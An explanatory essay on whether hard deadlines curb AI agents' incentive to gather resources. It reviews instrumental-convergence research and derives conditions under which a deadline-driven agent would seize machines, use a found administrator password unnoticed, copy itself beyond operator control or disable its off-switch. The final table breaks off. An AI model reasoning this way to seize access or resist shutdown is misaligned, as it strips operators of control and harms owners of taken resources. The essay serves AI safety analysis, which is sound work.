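# Hard deadlines and the incentive for AI agents to seize resources early

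## What a hard deadline is and what the agent is rewarded for

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing for itself what to do next, such as running code, buying computing time or sending a message. People often give agents tasks with deadlines. A deadline is hard if nothing the agent does after it can change the agent's reward. The simplest goal of this kind gives a reward of 1 if the agent finishes the task by the deadline and 0 otherwise. AI safety researchers worry that capable agents will gather far more computing power, money and access than anyone meant them to have. A hard deadline might seem to limit this, because an agent that gains nothing after the deadline would have no apparent reason to take more than the task requires.

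("Cares" is shorthand. An agent cares about something if that thing affects the score by which the agent ranks its plans, and nothing about feelings follows.)

A hard deadline removes every reason for an agent to hold resources after the deadline, but leaves any reasons to hold them before it. How strong those reasons are depends on exactly what the agent's score rewards.

### Instrumental convergence

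The worry about resources rests on the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same means useful. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, counted self-protection and acquiring resources among these means, and called them drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argued that some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent can seek money or machines without valuing them for their own sake, just as airline passengers, in an example from Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, buy tickets to get somewhere and not because they enjoy buying them. The thesis is about what most goals lead to by default, so particular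 goals can be exceptions. Researchers disagree about how much it predicts. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that randomly chosen desires favour choices that leave less to chance, but does not find that they favour power-seeking in general. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees "at least an element of truth" in the claim about power but doubts that it is useful for prediction, since nobody can rank many of an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

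*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives two reasons for an agent to acquire resources quickly: it can use them for longer, and it gets to them before others do. A deadline weakens the first reason but doesn't eliminate it, since a machine obtained on Thursday is still useful for about a day before a Friday deadline. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a similar case, in which the agent acts over a finite number of steps and only the final state of the world counts. The agent still gathers resources unless its utility function (the rule that assigns a value to each outcome) gives it a specific reason not to, so a final date alone does not remove the incentive. However, the agent in this model can act in every region of its world at once, so gathering in one place takes no time from work in another, and there is no overseer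 who might stop it. The model therefore doesn't show what happens when gathering uses up working time or provokes a shutdown.

### The definition of a fixed deadline

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives a precise definition of a fixed deadline. It considers agents that need time to compute, and tasks that end when the agent commits to a final action. Its example is a machine that reads the address on a letter and has to send it to a bin before the next letter arrives. Such a task has a fixed deadline if it meets two conditions. The first is that committing to a given action earns the same at any time before the deadline. The second is that nothing the agent does after the deadline affects utility. Formally, if one course of action is at least as good as another when the deadline arrives, no later action reverses that ranking.

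Russell and Subramanian treat a deadline as mainly a constraint on the utility function, rather than a feature of the environment like the number of bins. They illustrate this with the opposite of a deadline, the starter's pistol. A sprinter and a student with an essay due face the same kind of clock, but the sprinter earns something only by running after the shot, and the student only by handing in the essay before the bell. So at five o'clock on Friday, the agent's score stops changing, but nothing else in the world has to. The machines may keep running, the accounts may keep their balances, and the agent may still be able to act.

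Under this definition, an agent loses no reward by using the time before the deadline, which matters for resource acquisition. Russell and Subramanian prove that, with a known deadline, the best program in their setting runs the highest-quality decision procedure that can finish in time. Suppose an agent has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With eight seconds available, it should run the slowest, and it would gain nothing by answering sooner. Likewise, an agent with a week can spend Monday preparing without a penalty for lateness, provided the preparation leaves it better placed by Friday.

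This depends on knowing when the deadline falls. Uncertainty about the deadline favours work that finishes sooner. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3 and is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while the 5-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5 and is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

### Success by the deadline

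Russell and Subramanian's definition allows any utility values. The success-by-deadline goal is the special case with only two of them. If a plan succeeds by the deadline with probability p, its expected utility is

1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p,

so maximising expected utility and maximising the probability of success come to the same thing. Arming, Bartocci and colleagues (2018), in *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs*, state the same equivalence for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent whose actions lead from state to state with certain probabilities. Their objective takes the value 1 on every run that reaches a target state and 0 on every other run. They also give a version that counts only arrivals within k steps, and this is a success-by-deadline goal with its deadline at step k.

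An agent with this goal compares plans by their probability of success, so expense and permission matter only where they affect that probability. If a plan that takes over a data centre succeeds with probability 0.98 and a plan that stays on one laptop succeeds with probability 0.97, the agent prefers the data centre. Its score has no penalty for using more than the job requires, so no quantity of resources is enough while the probability can still rise. It nearly always can, if only because there is always another check to run, as Bostrom observes of an agent told to make 32 paperclips.

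A small example makes the quantities easier to follow. An agent is searching for an answer, say a password or a chemical compound with some property, and the answer is either in hand by the deadline or it is not. One machine has a success rate of 0.05 per day. That is, over any short stretch of searching, the chance of finding the answer is 0.05 times the length of the stretch in days, however long the search has already gone on. The probability that one machine has found the answer after D days is then

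P(D) = 1 − exp(−0.05 × D).

For a search that starts on Monday morning and has to finish by Friday evening, D is 5 and the probability is about 22 percent. It rises to about 63 percent over 20 days and about 95 percent over 60. Machines search independently, so n of them have a combined rate of 0.05 × n per day. Operators who gave the agent one machine and five days may well feel that they gave it what the job requires, but by the agent's own measure it will fail nearly four times in five.

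### Goals that resemble a deadline

Several other ways of scoring the same search are easy to confuse with this one. The table shows the score each gives to four possible weeks, with the deadline at the end of day 5. Under the "as soon as possible" goal, the score falls by 0.1 for each day before the first answer. The discounted goal multiplies the reward for each answer by 0.9 for every day that passes.

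| Goal | Answer on day 2 | Answer on day 4 | Answer on day 6 | Answers on days 2 and 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success by the deadline | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| As soon as possible | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Discounted reward | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| Total up to the deadline | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

"As soon as possible" corresponds to what Russell and Subramanian call a fixed time cost, where every unit of delay lowers utility by the same amount. They add that no real task has exactly this form, since utilities are finite and the penalty cannot grow forever. Under a fixed time cost, a day of preparation is worthwhile only if it shortens the remaining wait by more than a day on average. An agent in a hurry may therefore still have reason to gather resources. Suppose one machine takes 20 days on average to find the answer, and two days of preparation with no searching would secure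 a second machine. Preparing reduces the average wait to 12 days, including the preparation, so an impatient agent should prepare. There is also no date after which the agent stops wanting the answer.

Discounting is the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent by rewarding what it does. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard formula, in which a discount factor below 1 shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay. The weights become tiny but never reach zero, so a discounting agent has no deadline after which rewards stop counting. How far discounting restrains the agent from acquiring resources depends on the rate. Bostrom grants that a very high discount rate strongly discourages investment, but he also argues that exponential discounting need never end expansion, because the same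 factor shrinks both the future benefits and the future drawbacks of one more acquisition.

A total counted up to a final date also has a deadline, so it is the easiest goal to mistake for a success-by-deadline goal. The difference is that a second answer adds to the total but does not add to a success-by-deadline score. If there are many answers to find, one machine finds an average of 0.25 answers in five days and forty machines find an average of ten, so the expected total grows in proportion to the number of machines. But the probability of finding at least one answer cannot exceed 1, however many machines the agent has. Omohundro's best-known example is a chess robot that wants to win as many games as possible. Its goal is also a running total, though without a final date, so conclusions about its incentive to acquire computers and money do not carry over unchanged to an agent that needs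 one success. Arming and colleagues connect the two kinds of goal by showing that if the agent receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the target and nothing afterwards, the total becomes the 0-or-1 score.

### Switching the agent off

The table has no row for a limit on how long the agent runs, because such a limit is a fact about the environment, not a way of scoring the agent. An operator who switches an agent off every Friday evening has decided when it stops acting, but not whether its score depends on what happens on Saturday.

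Pardo and colleagues ran experiments on two kinds of time limit. Some tasks end at the limit. In others, the limit is only used in training, to reset the agent often and show it more varied situations. For the second kind, they trained a simulated hopping robot in runs of 200 steps, using a method that treats each cut-off as an interruption and adds an estimate of the reward still to come. The robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. When only the reward earned before the limit counted, and the agent could observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward in the last moments to gain distance, since the fall that followed did not reduce its reward.

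A shutdown scheduled for Friday is an obstacle for an agent whose goals extend past Friday. Omohundro's chess robot can't win games after someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent the unplugging. It also has a reason to copy itself, or to create proxy agents that will promote its goal if it fails. If it knows when it will be shut down, it has until then to do these things. In that case, the off-switch would create a deadline for taking control, the opposite of what its designers wanted. An agent with a true success-by-deadline goal has no such reason to outlast Friday, but it does have a strong reason to stay switched on until the task is done.

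An agent can also run for longer than the period it cares about. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, a 2021 paper on safety mechanisms, describes an agent that acts indefinitely but only ever plans N steps ahead.

### Episodes and myopia

An episode is the stretch of activity over which a trained agent's reward is counted. Its end is a deadline for the training process, but it is less clear whether it is one for the agent. *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines the episode by what training actively punishes a model for neglecting. If the adjustments made in training respond only to what happens within ten minutes of each action, the episode is ten minutes long, whatever the designers intended. A model could ignore everything later without being corrected, but it could also care about what comes later, because training does not directly teach it to be indifferent to events after the episode.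 The schemers of the title are models with goals that extend beyond the episode. Russell and Subramanian make a related distinction by placing the utility function outside the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. A hard deadline in the reward is therefore weaker evidence of a hard deadline in the agent's goal than it looks, which matters for any safety design that relies on short episodes.

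In the strict sense used by *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a myopic, or short-sighted, agent maximises only the reward of the present step. *MONA* (2025) uses the word in much the same way, for training that counts only the reward of the next action. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* applies it more loosely to the agent with the N-step plan, which never invests in capabilities that take more than N steps to pay off. An agent with a hard deadline on Friday is not myopic in the strict sense, because on Monday it considers everything up to Friday. It also differs from the N-step planner, which always looks the same number of steps ahead, because the time left before a deadline shrinks. An investment that takes two days to pay off can therefore be worth making on Monday but not on Friday morning.

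## Why more resources still raise the chance of success, and what seizing them risks

### A cauldron to fill by 1 pm

Some goals look too small to need any extra resources. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* adapts an example from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. Arbital adds a 1 pm deadline that isn't in the cartoon. This makes it a success-by-deadline goal, where the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by then and 0 otherwise.

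The goal covers one cauldron and nothing that happens after 1 pm, and no outcome is worth more than 1. A few buckets of water ought to earn the maximum. Arbital's argument that the broomstick will carry on anyway has four steps:

1. The broomstick ranks its plans by expected utility, which for this goal is the probability that the cauldron is full in time.
2. That probability never quite reaches 1. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broomstick's cameras may be faulty, or a memory error may have left it with a false record. (The general principle is Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving any claim about the world a probability of exactly 0 or 1.)
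3. One more bucket makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full.
4. So a plan with the extra bucket scores higher than a plan without it, and the same comparison holds for the bucket after that.

As a result, there is always a more laborious plan that scores a little higher, so the broomstick does best by exerting as much effort as it can. In the cartoon, it also builds helpers that keep pouring, and it repairs itself after Mickey tries to destroy it. Both actions make sense for an agent that ranks plans this way.

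The limits on the goal fail to limit the effort because they apply to outcomes, while the broomstick chooses among plans. A full cauldron is worth 1. No plan guarantees a full cauldron, so no plan is worth 1, and there is always some room for improvement. (Arbital's own remedy is to let the broomstick accept any plan that is likely enough to work.)

Bostrom makes the same argument without a deadline in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted at length in a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). His AI has to make a million paperclips. A "sensible Bayesian agent", meaning one that adjusts its probabilities as evidence comes in, would never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it would go on making paperclips in case it had fallen short. Bostrom then imagines it building a huge computer to help it think of obscure ways it might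 have failed. He doesn't think asking for a range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million, would help, since the agent could still doubt whether it had hit the range. He calls this pattern infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, tells the story with ten paperclips. The number makes little difference, but the lack of a deadline matters because Bostrom's agent always has time for another check, whereas the broomstick has only until 1 pm to improve its chances.

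Both stories concern jobs that are easy to do but hard to be certain about. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a harder job. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recounts his example of an agent that has to prove a mathematical conjecture and turns the entire planet into computers to maximise its probability of success. The extra computers work on the proof itself, and they could raise the probability a great deal, because an agent with one computer may well never find a proof. Leaving people any resources for their own purposes would lower the probability, since the agent could have used those for computing too.

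The weak point in the cauldron argument is the third step, which assumes that more effort raises the probability of success, or at least doesn't lower it. That is reasonable if the broomstick is alone in the workshop. But suppose the cauldron is half full, Mickey is standing by with an axe, and the broomstick is considering diverting the river. This would deliver plenty of water, but it might also get the broomstick chopped up before the cauldron is full. The argument shows that the broomstick would take any improvement that had no downside, however small, but not how large the improvements are or what the broomstick would risk for them.

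### Extra copies and common causes

Redundancy is a good place to put numbers on the improvements, because the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that several copies of an agent attempt the same task and one success is enough. Each copy fails with probability q, regardless of what happens to the others. All k copies fail with probability q^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − q^k.

Adding another copy raises the chance of success by q^k × (1 − q), the probability that the first k copies all fail and the new one succeeds. The table shows this increase for q = 0.1. Its last column also includes a 0.02 chance of an event that makes every copy fail at once.

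| Copies | Chance of success | Added by the latest copy | Chance of success with a common cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.882 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.9702 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.97902 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.979902 |
| 5 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 0.979990 |
| 6 | 0.999999 | 0.000009 | 0.979999 |

Without a common cause of failure, each copy adds a tenth as much as the one before, and the gain never reaches zero. An online essay, *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, objects that a button-pressing robot has no need to raise its probability of pressing the button "from five nines to six nines". The sixth copy in the table does just that. A commenter replied that the objection relies on the absurdity of the scenario, which seems right but incomplete. An agent with a success-by-deadline goal will start a sixth copy if it loses nothing by doing so. But the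 objection is right that the gain is small. The sixth copy adds nine chances in a million, so the agent would not accept even a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing the task to get it.

The gains are much larger on a hard task. In the five-day password search, a single machine fails with probability 0.78, so q = 0.78 in the same formula. A second machine adds 17 percentage points, an eleventh adds about 2, and the agent needs nineteen machines to reach 99 percent (ignoring the time it takes to get them). An agent with this task has a strong reason to want more machines long before its chance of success gets near 99.9999 percent.

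Extra copies protect only against failures that affect one copy at a time. A power cut, a bug that every copy shares, or an operator who switches off the whole system can stop every copy at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If such a failure has probability 0.02, and each of k copies otherwise fails independently with probability q, the chance of success is 0.98 × (1 − q^k), so adding copies can never raise it above 0.98. With q = 0.1 and two copies running, halving the probability of a common-cause failure to 0.01 would raise the chance of success by 0.0099, already more than the 0.0088 gained from a third copy. With three running, halving it would add 0.0100, while a fourth copy would add only 0.0009.

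To protect itself against a common cause such as a power cut, the agent might want a generator or a copy in another city. Against a shutdown by the operator, it might ask the operator to wait until the task is done, move a copy to a machine the operator doesn't control, or disable the off-switch. These actions differ in what they take from other people. Tarsney points out that power isn't always a contest. Among friends who would all accept anyone's choice of pizza toppings, each has complete power over the order. But when two parties want different things and neither will defer, one can secure an outcome only if the other can't prevent it. Renting another machine may take nothing from the operator, but an agent that makes itself safe from the off-switch against the operator's wishes leaves the operator unable to use it. So an agent that starts by adding copies, which may be harmless, can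 soon gain more by taking control away from people.

Tampering with an off-switch can also get an agent switched off, of course. Suppose that the attempt fails with probability f, that failure loses the task, and that success removes the common cause completely. Let c be the probability that the common cause would have struck anyway. Then the chances of success are

without the attempt: (1 − c) × (1 − q^k)

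with the attempt: (1 − f) × (1 − q^k).

The number of copies cancels out, and the agent tampers with the switch only if f is less than c, meaning that tampering is less likely to end the task than leaving the switch alone. With c at 0.02, an agent that expects operators to catch it even one time in twenty would leave the switch alone. But if operators would interrupt the task half the time for unrelated reasons, the agent would accept almost a 50 percent chance of failure. If operators use the switch only when they catch an agent tampering, c is zero and the agent has no reason to tamper.

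### Useful to have and rational to pursue

The arithmetic so far has mostly concerned the benefits of having resources, and Gallow objects that people often stop there. He finds two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. The first is that resources, technology and so on would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow finds the first plausible for some of the things on Bostrom's list but says the second doesn't follow from it. For example, being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take and he would probably fail. Whether pursuing something is rational depends on what the agent must give up, how likely the pursuit is to work, what happens if it doesn't, and what else the agent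 could be doing.

Gallow thinks that talk of incentives makes this gap easy to miss. If someone writes that an AI "will be incentivised" to acquire computers, they may mean that it would be better off with them or that it would be rational to acquire them. He calls moving from the first claim to the second a motte-and-bailey, in which people defend the easier claim and then rely on the harder one. An AI with a hard deadline would nearly always be better off with more computers, but showing that it would be rational to acquire them requires an estimate of the risk.

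Some people have replied to Gallow that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligent agent. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. His answer is fair when those desires are unknown, which is the case he examines. It has less force when the agent's goal is to succeed by a deadline, because that goal specifies its desires. The only downside such an agent recognises is a lower probability of finishing in time, so acquiring resources could have less downside for a more capable agent, which might be better at avoiding detection.

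Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the same two claims, calling them Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Whereas Gallow's billionaire example depends on the chance of failure, this one depends on an agent having several goals and being unwilling to sacrifice all the others for one. An agent whose only goal was to succeed by a deadline would not have these scruples.

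Much therefore depends on whether anyone will build such single-minded agents. Thorstad doubts that capable systems will take instructions this way. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is some evidence that the model did not treat the literal instruction as its only goal. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a task, where the shortcut might be as ordinary as using an unattended server and nobody would ask the agent about it first.

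Gallow concedes a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. He proves it for Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires, under certain assumptions about the draw. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each possible outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, one with two equally likely outcomes scores about 0.71, and one with four equally likely outcomes scores 0.5. The higher an act's score, the more likely Sia's desires are to make it her best option.

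If an act could lead to many different worlds, Sia will probably like some and dislike others, so the act's average value tends to be middling. An act with a single outcome is as good or as bad as that outcome, so it is more often the best choice and more often the worst. The resulting bias toward such acts can be mild. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

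This bias doesn't support the cauldron argument, because it concerns a different sort of certainty. An act leaves little to chance in Gallow's sense if its consequences are predictable, whether or not they are good. Smashing the cauldron at noon would leave very little to chance, but the broomstick would never do it. The bias may even count against gaining new abilities. Gallow thinks that cognitive enhancement, if anything, leaves more to chance, because Sia can't know what she will choose once her mind has changed. Similarly, controlling the building may make the rest of the week more predictable for an agent, but trying to take control adds a new uncertainty.

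### A test for seizure

The benefits and the risk can go into one comparison. Let p0 be the agent's chance of finishing in time without seizing anything, s the chance that a seizure works, and p1 the chance of finishing in time after a successful seizure. Assume for now that a failed seizure loses the task. An agent that attempts the seizure then succeeds at the task with probability s × p1, so seizure pays only if

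s × p1 > p0, or equivalently s > p0 / p1.

Suppose the resources are so useful that p1 is 0.9999. The table shows how likely the seizure must be to succeed before the agent would attempt it.

| Chance of success without seizure (p0) | Seizure must work with probability above | Highest risk of failure the agent would accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | about 1 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | about 10 percent |
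| 0.5 | 0.500 | about 50 percent |
| 0.22 | 0.220 | about 78 percent |

When p1 is close to 1, the condition is very nearly that the seizure must be more likely to work than the task itself. An agent that is 99 percent sure of finishing would not accept a 2 percent risk of being shut down, however many computers it could gain. The row for 0.22 describes the password search with one machine and five days. If seizing forty machines takes no time, they find the password with probability 0.99995, and the agent should try to seize them even if it expects to fail three times out of four.

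Easy tasks therefore deter risky seizure, but not seizure that is nearly safe. Suppose the agent with a 0.99 chance of success finds an administrator's password in a shared folder and thinks it has a 0.995 chance of using it unnoticed. Seizing raises its chance of success to 0.995 × 0.9999, or about 0.9949. That gain of about half a percentage point is enough to favor seizing, even though the agent was almost certain to finish anyway. Likewise, in the flooded workshop, extra buckets hardly put the job at risk, so even a tiny gain is worth having.

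The comparison uses the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* limits its concern about AI takeover to attempts that have at least some realistic chance of success from the AI's perspective, and it assumes that this perspective is reasonably accurate. An agent with an easy task would need much more than a realistic chance to make seizure worthwhile, but one that overrates its own stealth may not be deterred. If it believes that s is 0.995 when it is really 0.6, it will attempt the seizure, and four times in ten it will lose a task that it would almost certainly have finished. The failed attempt is a bad result by the agent's own measure, and it can still harm the owners of whatever the agent tried to take.

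It also matters what happens after a failed attempt. Operators might shut the agent down, or they might simply revoke the extra access and let it get on with its work. If the agent still has a chance pf of finishing after a failed seizure, the condition becomes

s > (p0 − pf) / (p1 − pf).

If an agent has a 0.99 chance of success and getting caught seizing resources would lower it only to 0.98, a seizure has to work just over half the time to be worth attempting, instead of the 99 percent required if getting caught meant certain failure. If a failed seizure leaves the agent's chance of success unchanged, any possibility of the seizure working is enough. An easy task therefore restrains an agent only if misbehaving puts its success at risk. This is why an agent with a success-by-deadline goal would always ask for more machines if neither asking nor being refused lowered its chance of success,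 and why operators who tolerate failed seizures would see more of them.

A hard task doesn't always favour seizure either. The condition depends on the ratio of p0 to p1, so resources have to make a large proportional difference. If seizing a data centre would raise an agent's chance of finishing from 0.5 to only 0.6, the seizure would need to work more than 83 percent of the time to be worthwhile. An agent whose chance would rise from 0.001 to 0.01 gains less than one percentage point, but it would still accept a nearly 90 percent risk that the seizure fails.

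### How much a limited goal is worth risking

Carlsmith makes much the same point about risk in *Scheming AIs*, when discussing how ambitious an AI's goals must be before it would attempt a takeover. Many people could make good use of a billion dollars, and they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for that amount. But few of them try to found billion-dollar companies, because seeking power has downsides and might not work. Carlsmith thinks that stories of infrastructure profusion make most sense for a superintelligence that faces no obstacles or trade-offs. The extra infrastructure contributes very little compared with the first paperclip or the first few checks, so if building it interferes with those at all, it is unlikely to be worthwhile. An AI that can't yet escape human control does face obstacles and trade-offs.

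He also shows that the AI's choice depends heavily on whether its goal has a ceiling. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible. It can make a dozen now, or wait for a chance at a takeover that would let it make 10^70. Even if the takeover has only a one-in-a-billion chance of working, the expected number of paperclips is 10^61, so the AI waits. Now suppose it only wants to make at least one paperclip. A takeover would still help a little, because the AI could make more back-up paperclips and build more computers to check them. But a one-in-a-billion chance of success is now worth only a billionth of fully achieving the goal, so the AI makes the dozen paperclips now.

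If the task has a deadline and an upper limit, the agent might have to make between three and five paperclips by 5 pm. With a roll of wire and a working machine, it might have a 0.999 chance of success, so seizing more resources could add at most 0.001. Extra paperclip machines could even lower that chance, since a sixth paperclip would count as a failure. More careful counting and some protection against interruptions before 5 pm would help, but the agent would accept very little risk to get either.

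Even a limited goal can be unsafe in some situations. Carlsmith notes that if an AI wants one paperclip and currently can't make any, a takeover may be its best plan even with poor odds. In the test, p0 is then zero, so any seizure that might lead to success beats doing nothing. Operators might give an agent a modest task without realising that their own restrictions make it impossible by Friday. That agent would have more reason to break the restrictions than one with a grander goal it can easily reach.

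There is a separate question of how much an agent would seize. Thorstad stresses that evidence of agents pursuing some power isn't evidence of agents pursuing enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want to be paid, he observes, far fewer would rob a bank, and very few want to rule the world. A success-by-deadline goal gives an agent its own reason for moderation. If it has several possible seizures, it prefers the one with the highest value of s × p1. Consider an agent with an even chance of finishing its task and two opportunities:

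- It could take over an idle server, which would work with probability 0.95 and raise its chance of finishing to 0.9. The overall chance is 0.855.
- It could take over a whole data centre, which would work with probability 0.6 and raise its chance of finishing to 0.999. The overall chance is about 0.6.

Both are above 0.5, but the server is much better. Once the agent has the server, even complete control of the world could add at most 0.1 to its chance of finishing. As long as bigger seizures are noticeably riskier, an agent with a ceiling on its score will tend to choose small ones. If they aren't riskier, perhaps because the agent is far more capable than anyone who might stop it, the ceiling provides no protection, and the agent might again choose the planet-sized computer.

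### Near-absolute power and what kind of power an agent wants

Tarsney finds a similar trade-off without assuming anything about the agent's final goals. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. One position is more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities for the various outcomes. In the strongest case, the range widens in every direction, as it might if the agent had more of an all-purpose resource such as money, energy or computing power. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would then do better in the more powerful position, and Tarsney shows that it would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. The test for seizure quantifies this choice for the special case in which the bad outcome is a lost task. Tarsney admits that real choices are rarely this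 simple, because most of them open some possibilities and close others.

The prediction is firmer for agents that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. No agent is likely to have that, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, since expected utility changes gradually as an agent's options improve. He expects it to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. For an agent with a deadline, nearly absolute power means that p1 is close to 1 for almost any task it might have, if it gains that power in time. Very good prospects mean a high p0, and the loss from seeking power could take the form of a low s. Tarsney expects his results to predict less in a world of many powerful actors that no agent can hope to dominate, and p1 is also lower in such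 a world. If an agent has an even chance of success without seizing resources and could raise it only to 0.7 by seizing them, the seizure would need to work more than 71 percent of the time to improve its chances.

His results also bear on which resources an agent would want. He distinguishes agents that are easy to please, for which most outcomes are nearly as good as possible, from agents that are hard to please, for which most outcomes are nearly as bad as possible. An easy-to-please agent mainly wants protection against a few disasters, while a hard-to-please agent wants the ability to bring about a few rare successes. The example in his proof uses utilities of 0 and 1, so it applies directly to success-by-deadline goals. With ten possible outcomes, it offers the agent a choice between two positions:

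- In the protective position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and chance then picks evenly among the other nine.
- In the productive position, the agent can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

If nine outcomes count as success and one as failure, the protective position guarantees success and the productive position gives a chance of about 0.92. If only one outcome counts as success, the protective position gives a chance of about 0.11 and the productive position gives 0.25. An agent in the first case chooses the protective position and an agent in the second chooses the productive one, so no single ranking of the positions by power can predict both choices.

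Tasks with deadlines can resemble either case. An agent that has to keep a website online until Friday will succeed unless something goes wrong, so it would value back-ups, spare power and control over anyone who could interrupt it. An agent that has to find a password by Friday will fail by default, so it would value machines. The website agent probably starts with a high chance of success and would risk little to get these resources, while the password agent starts with a 22 percent chance and would risk a lot.

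But suppose the password agent obtains forty machines, and there is a 2 percent chance that an operator will interrupt the search. Without an interruption, the agent is almost certain to find the password by Friday, so a forty-first machine would barely help. The off-switch is now the largest remaining threat to the task, but the agent would try to disable it only if the attempt had less than a 2 percent chance of making the task fail.

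## How the length of the deadline decides whether resources are gathered first

An agent can rarely obtain forty machines instantly. It has to earn money, apply for access or break into accounts, and it may have to stop searching for the password while it does so. In that case, gathering machines first is worthwhile only if the deadline leaves enough time for them to make up for the lost search time.

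### Machines in place of days

In the password search, n machines working for D days succeed with probability

1 − exp(−0.05 × n × D).

The chance of success depends only on the number of machines, n, multiplied by the number of days, D, so ten machines running for one day have the same chance as one machine running for ten days. A 99 percent chance takes about 92 machine-days. A single machine that nobody disturbs reaches that in 92 days, without the agent acquiring anything. If the deadline is in ten days, the agent needs about 9.2 machines from the start.

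A deadline can therefore create an incentive to gather resources. If an agent has one machine, will never be interrupted, and doesn't care when it finds the password, it will almost certainly find it eventually. A second machine would cut the average wait from 20 days to 10, but that doesn't matter to this agent. Even if it wanted to check the answer many times, as the broomstick would, it would have unlimited time to do so on one machine. With a ten-day deadline, the same agent has only a 39 percent chance of success, and getting more machines is the obvious way to raise it.

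Dropping a deadline removes the pressure on a patient agent to gather resources first only if the agent can also expect to keep running. The threat of shutdown works like a deadline on an unknown date. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each day that the operators shut the agent down. One machine then finds the password before the shutdown with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or about 83 percent, while ten machines raise the probability to 98 percent.

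Extra machines can make up for a shorter deadline only when the work can be done in parallel. If a bacterial culture takes a week to grow, using more laboratories will not make it ready in five days.

### An acquisition phase and a working phase

A model with two phases shows what happens when gathering takes time. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and doesn't describe any real agent. The agent starts with one machine and has T days. During the acquisition phase, which lasts a days, it uses everything it has to get more machines, perhaps by selling computing time and spending the income on further machines. Its resources grow at rate g, so they multiply by e^(ga). It then searches with all of them for the remaining T − a days. Its chance of success is

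1 − exp(−0.05 × e^(ga) × (T − a)).

This is highest when the number of machine-days, e^(ga) × (T − a), is highest. Setting the derivative with respect to a equal to zero gives

g × (T − a) = 1, so a = T − 1/g.

If T is less than 1/g, this value of a is negative, and the agent does best to search from the start.

Considering one more hour of gathering gives the same result. The agent loses an hour of searching on every machine it already has, but its stock of machines grows at a rate of g per hour, and the new machines search for all the time that remains. The gain exceeds the loss as long as g times the remaining time is more than 1. New machines therefore need 1/g hours to make up for the lost searching, and the best plan is to gather until exactly that much time is left. The search rate of 0.05 doesn't appear in this rule, so as long as gathering is safe, the difficulty of the task affects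 how much the agent gains by gathering but not how long it should gather.

If resources double every day, g is about 0.69 and the payback time is 1.44 days. The table shows the best plan for four deadlines.

| Deadline | Best acquisition phase | Machines when the search starts | Chance of success | Chance without gathering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | none | 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 days | 0.56 days | 1.5 | 10.1% | 9.5% |
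| 5 days | 3.56 days | 12 | 57% | 22% |
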